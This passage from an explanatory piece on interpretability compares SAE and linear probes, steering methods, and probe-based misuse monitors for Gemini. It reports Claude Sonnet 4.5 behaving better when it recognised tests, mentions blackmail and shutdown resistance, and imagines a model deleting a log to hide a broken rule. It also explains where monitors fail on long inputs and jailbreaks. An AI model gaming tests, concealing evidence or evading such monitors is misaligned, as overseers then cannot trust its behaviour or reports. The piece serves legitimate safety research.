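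They also changed the test inputs in eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the changed inputs. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the SAE probe used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living room feature raised the probe's score on the changed text by 0.024, so the SAE probe, though readable, had also learned accidental patterns.

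Some apparent advantages of SAE probes came from comparing them with weak baselines. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found SAE probes slightly better at detecting requests related to misuse of biology, because they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using the highest activations could help SAE probes outperform a linear probe that reads only the last token, but SAE probes did not consistently beat a probe that uses attention to combine information from many tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a good alternative.

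SAEs sometimes do better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although they did worse when all the data was in English. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled data was scarce, ablating SAE features was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Still, someone with a concept in mind and some labelled examples should normally try a linear probe first.

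### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it. It used the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

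To test steering, they gave the model an unrelated instruction and tried to make its answer include the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This stops a method from scoring well just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

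| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
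| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and its lead was larger on the larger model. SAE features chosen by their published labels did poorly at both tasks. Using 144 labelled examples to choose a better feature brought detection close to the best methods but didn't improve steering. The detection task was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

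The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAE features. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has two activations, s + n and n, where s represents the concept and n is unrelated noise. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first activation, so the right direction for steering is (1, 0). Moving along the probe's direction also changes the second activation, which may do something else in the model. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along (1, 0), because the noise averages out. So a very accurate probe may give a poor steering vector, even if the model uses the concept.

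An SAE has separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back into the activations, which avoids this problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that the real problem in *AxBench* was the feature labels. A language model had written the published labels, and Wu and colleagues had themselves warned that such labels often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to features that were often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

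With these labels, features from several of the forums scored about as high on steering as the LoRA result Wu and colleagues reported, but lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, but skipping this step made the results only slightly worse. So a feature chosen only because it correlated with a tag could usually make the model write about the tag's topic.

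This suggests that the original scores understated how well steering works, but it doesn't reverse the ranking. The LoRA score came from a different set of concepts, and the new ones seem to have been easier, since prompting did better on them too. Keeping only the best matches also shows that some features steer well, not that an SAE will have a good feature for any given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for ordinary products. They think it is useful in research, to confirm that a feature's label describes what the feature does.

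### Finding concepts that nobody had labelled

In all these comparisons, the researchers chose the concept before they began. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, argues that this is the wrong test, because SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought of. It suggests using them to find unexpected biases in a model, or unknown factors that predict people's health.

In an early version of Smith and colleagues' experiment, for example, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked their data and found that every harmful prompt was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and said they might never have noticed them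 if they had used only linear probes.

The correction helped the linear probe too, so its near-perfect score partly depended on what the SAE had revealed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, by running an ordinary linear probe on a large amount of general text and reading the highest-scoring passages. That method still needs a labelled concept to train the probe, but it makes the SAE's success less distinctive.

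SAEs can also uncover mistakes in a dataset's labels. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that classified sentences about as accurately as the official labels, many of which were wrong. Google DeepMind's team similarly concluded that SAEs are good for finding something unexpected, but that researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better to build a dataset for it.

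### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic used both kinds of tool to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

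The researchers compared the model's activations at different stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that SAE features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became more active as training went on. Such features also responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. This suggested that the model represented something artificial about the situation, but it didn't show that the representation affected what the model did.

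The researchers then checked whether the features predicted the model's behaviour from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, says that the features accounted for only a small part of the variation in whether the model remarked that it was being tested and in whether it misbehaved. Predictions based only on activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything, were even weaker, though better than chance.

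The researchers then intervened with steering vectors made from SAE features and from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that described what followed as fiction and one that described it as real. Subtracting the difference between the activations for two such prompts should make the model represent the situation as less like a test. The model remarked less often that it was being tested, and its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

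The best of these vectors came from a single pair of prompts, a much simpler method than using SAEs. DeepMind's team would have expected SAE features to make this kind of steering easier, because the features were supposed to provide cleaner directions for concepts. Here SAEs did help researchers see what had changed in training.

The 8% comes from the same artificial tests, with activations that the researchers had altered, so it doesn't measure the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind's team doubted this but considered it important to check. The result does show that the original 0% was poor evidence of how the model would behave if it didn't think it was in a test.

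It also doesn't show that the model was hiding a plan. Anthropic pointed out that recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Even after the researchers suppressed that recognition, the model behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better.

A partial understanding was therefore enough to expose a flaw in the tests. The researchers had shown that a direction influenced the model's behaviour, a claim on the second rung of the ladder, but they didn't know how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its choices. Anthropic left those questions to future work with circuit-tracing methods. Without the answers, nobody could tell whether the model could still recognise a test in other ways after the subtraction, or predict how often it would misbehave outside the tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic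 tests, because even a perfect understanding of how a model acts in a contrived test would not establish how it acts elsewhere.

### Probes as monitors

A company that runs a model for millions of people may want to check every request for signs of misuse. A second language model could read each request, but this could double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because the first model computes its activations anyway, and the probe only does a little arithmetic on them.

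In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to detect such requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

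The researchers' main difficulty was with long inputs. They wanted to train on short prompts, because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much, but many real prompts contain whole documents or large amounts of code. An ordinary linear probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

Suppose ten tokens describe an attack and score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A 20-token prompt averages 2, so the probe flags it, but a 1,000-token prompt containing the same attack averages −0.94, so the probe misses it.

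Taking the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, since that score is 5 for both prompts. But a long document has many tokens, and a single stray 5 would set off an alarm. A compromise is to average the scores over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. The attack still scores 5, while a stray 5 among nine ordinary tokens scores only −0.4. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works roughly like this, with attention weights that let some tokens count for more than others. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier addressed the same problem with a moving average, in which each new token's score counts for half and the previous average for the other half.

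The new designs helped the probes handle longer inputs, but the probes also needed varied training examples to handle other changes in the data. Kramár and colleagues tested every probe on kinds of data that differed from its training data, including long documents, longer conversations and jailbreaks. They did not fully solve the problems with longer conversations and jailbreaks. They also found that probes with the same design and training data performed very differently depending on their random starting points, so it was worth training many and keeping the one that did best on validation data.

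False alarms matter more for a monitor than for most classifiers, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it caught every attack, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold to minimise a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily.

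The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below one threshold and flags it if the score is above a second, higher threshold. Otherwise, a language model decides. The combined system consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash for under 10% of requests and missed fewer attacks than Flash did alone. One version had a lower overall error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons was large.

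Anthropic's researchers have studied similar combinations. Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic papers, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that probes are a promising and inexpensive way to detect misuse and jailbreaks. The two companies' work is the clearest practical success for statistical probing so far. A monitor only has to predict whether a request is harmful, so correlation is enough, and it doesn't matter whether Gemini uses the probe's direction for anything. As reverse engineers would expect, though, a correlation found in short prompts may fail in long ones. Developers have dealt with this weakness by testing on many kinds of input, without finding out how the model represents an attack.

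### Probes for deception

Deception would be especially useful to detect because a deceptive answer may look good to anyone who reads it. Linear probes appear to have an advantage over SAEs here too. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

The harder problem is deciding which examples to call deceptive. People can usually label a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, even if they disagree about borderline cases. But whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true and why it gave the answer. If a model says that a train leaves at nine when the timetable lists it at ten, it could have given the same answer because it misread the timetable, was playing a character in a story, was following an instruction to give a false time,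 or was trying to make the user miss the train.

To train a probe for deception, a researcher could label every false statement as deceptive, but the probe might only detect errors, and it would miss statements that are true but misleading. She could get clear labels by telling the model to lie in half the examples. But the probe might then learn to detect the instruction, or role-play, and fail when a model deceives someone without being told to. To rule this out, she would need to test it on honest mistakes, fiction, falsehoods told on instruction, and deception that nobody asked for. Collecting examples of unrequested deception requires some way of knowing when the model is being deceptive, which the probe was meant to provide.

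Sonnet 4.5 shows that deception is hard to define as well as to measure. Many people would call a model deceptive if it behaved better in order to pass a test it recognised, but most would not if the test merely reminded it of its principles. The model could give the same answers in both cases, and a probe for test awareness might respond equally to both. A reported accuracy of, say, 95% for a deception probe therefore means little unless the researchers also explain how they defined deception and which innocent cases they included.

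### Investigating what a model did

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to work out what happened. Anthropic recommended in 2025 that studies of a model's internals become a standard part of pre-release safety assessments, and it has continued to conduct them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists such studies alongside tests of whether the model can evade safeguards and whether it favours transcripts it believes Claude wrote.

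Lindsey explained that Anthropic now also wants to study real incidents in this way. The information that an analysis of internals can add depends on the kind of tool. Investigators might, for instance, want to know whether a model that deleted a log file after breaking a rule was hiding the evidence or tidying up.

Researchers using an SAE, an activation oracle or a probe might find signs of "concealment" in the activations just before a model deletes a file. This correlational evidence suggests the hypothesis that the model is trying to conceal something, but the model might also represent concealment because it has noticed that deleting the file would look suspicious.

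The investigators could test the hypothesis with an intervention. They would run the model many times from the same point, because its choices are partly random, and suppress the concealment direction in half of the runs. If the model deleted the file in 40 of 100 ordinary runs but only 5 of 100 altered ones, the direction would probably have influenced the decision. They would still need to check that the change hadn't made the model worse at using files, for instance by asking it to delete something harmless.

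A mechanistic account would also trace how the model got from the broken rule to the deletion. That might show which information triggered the behaviour, and so which other situations would trigger it. The Sonnet 4.5 investigation used correlational and interventional tools but did not trace these steps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly describes the useful findings about deception, blackmail and resistance to shutdown in real models as coming from a very incomplete understanding.
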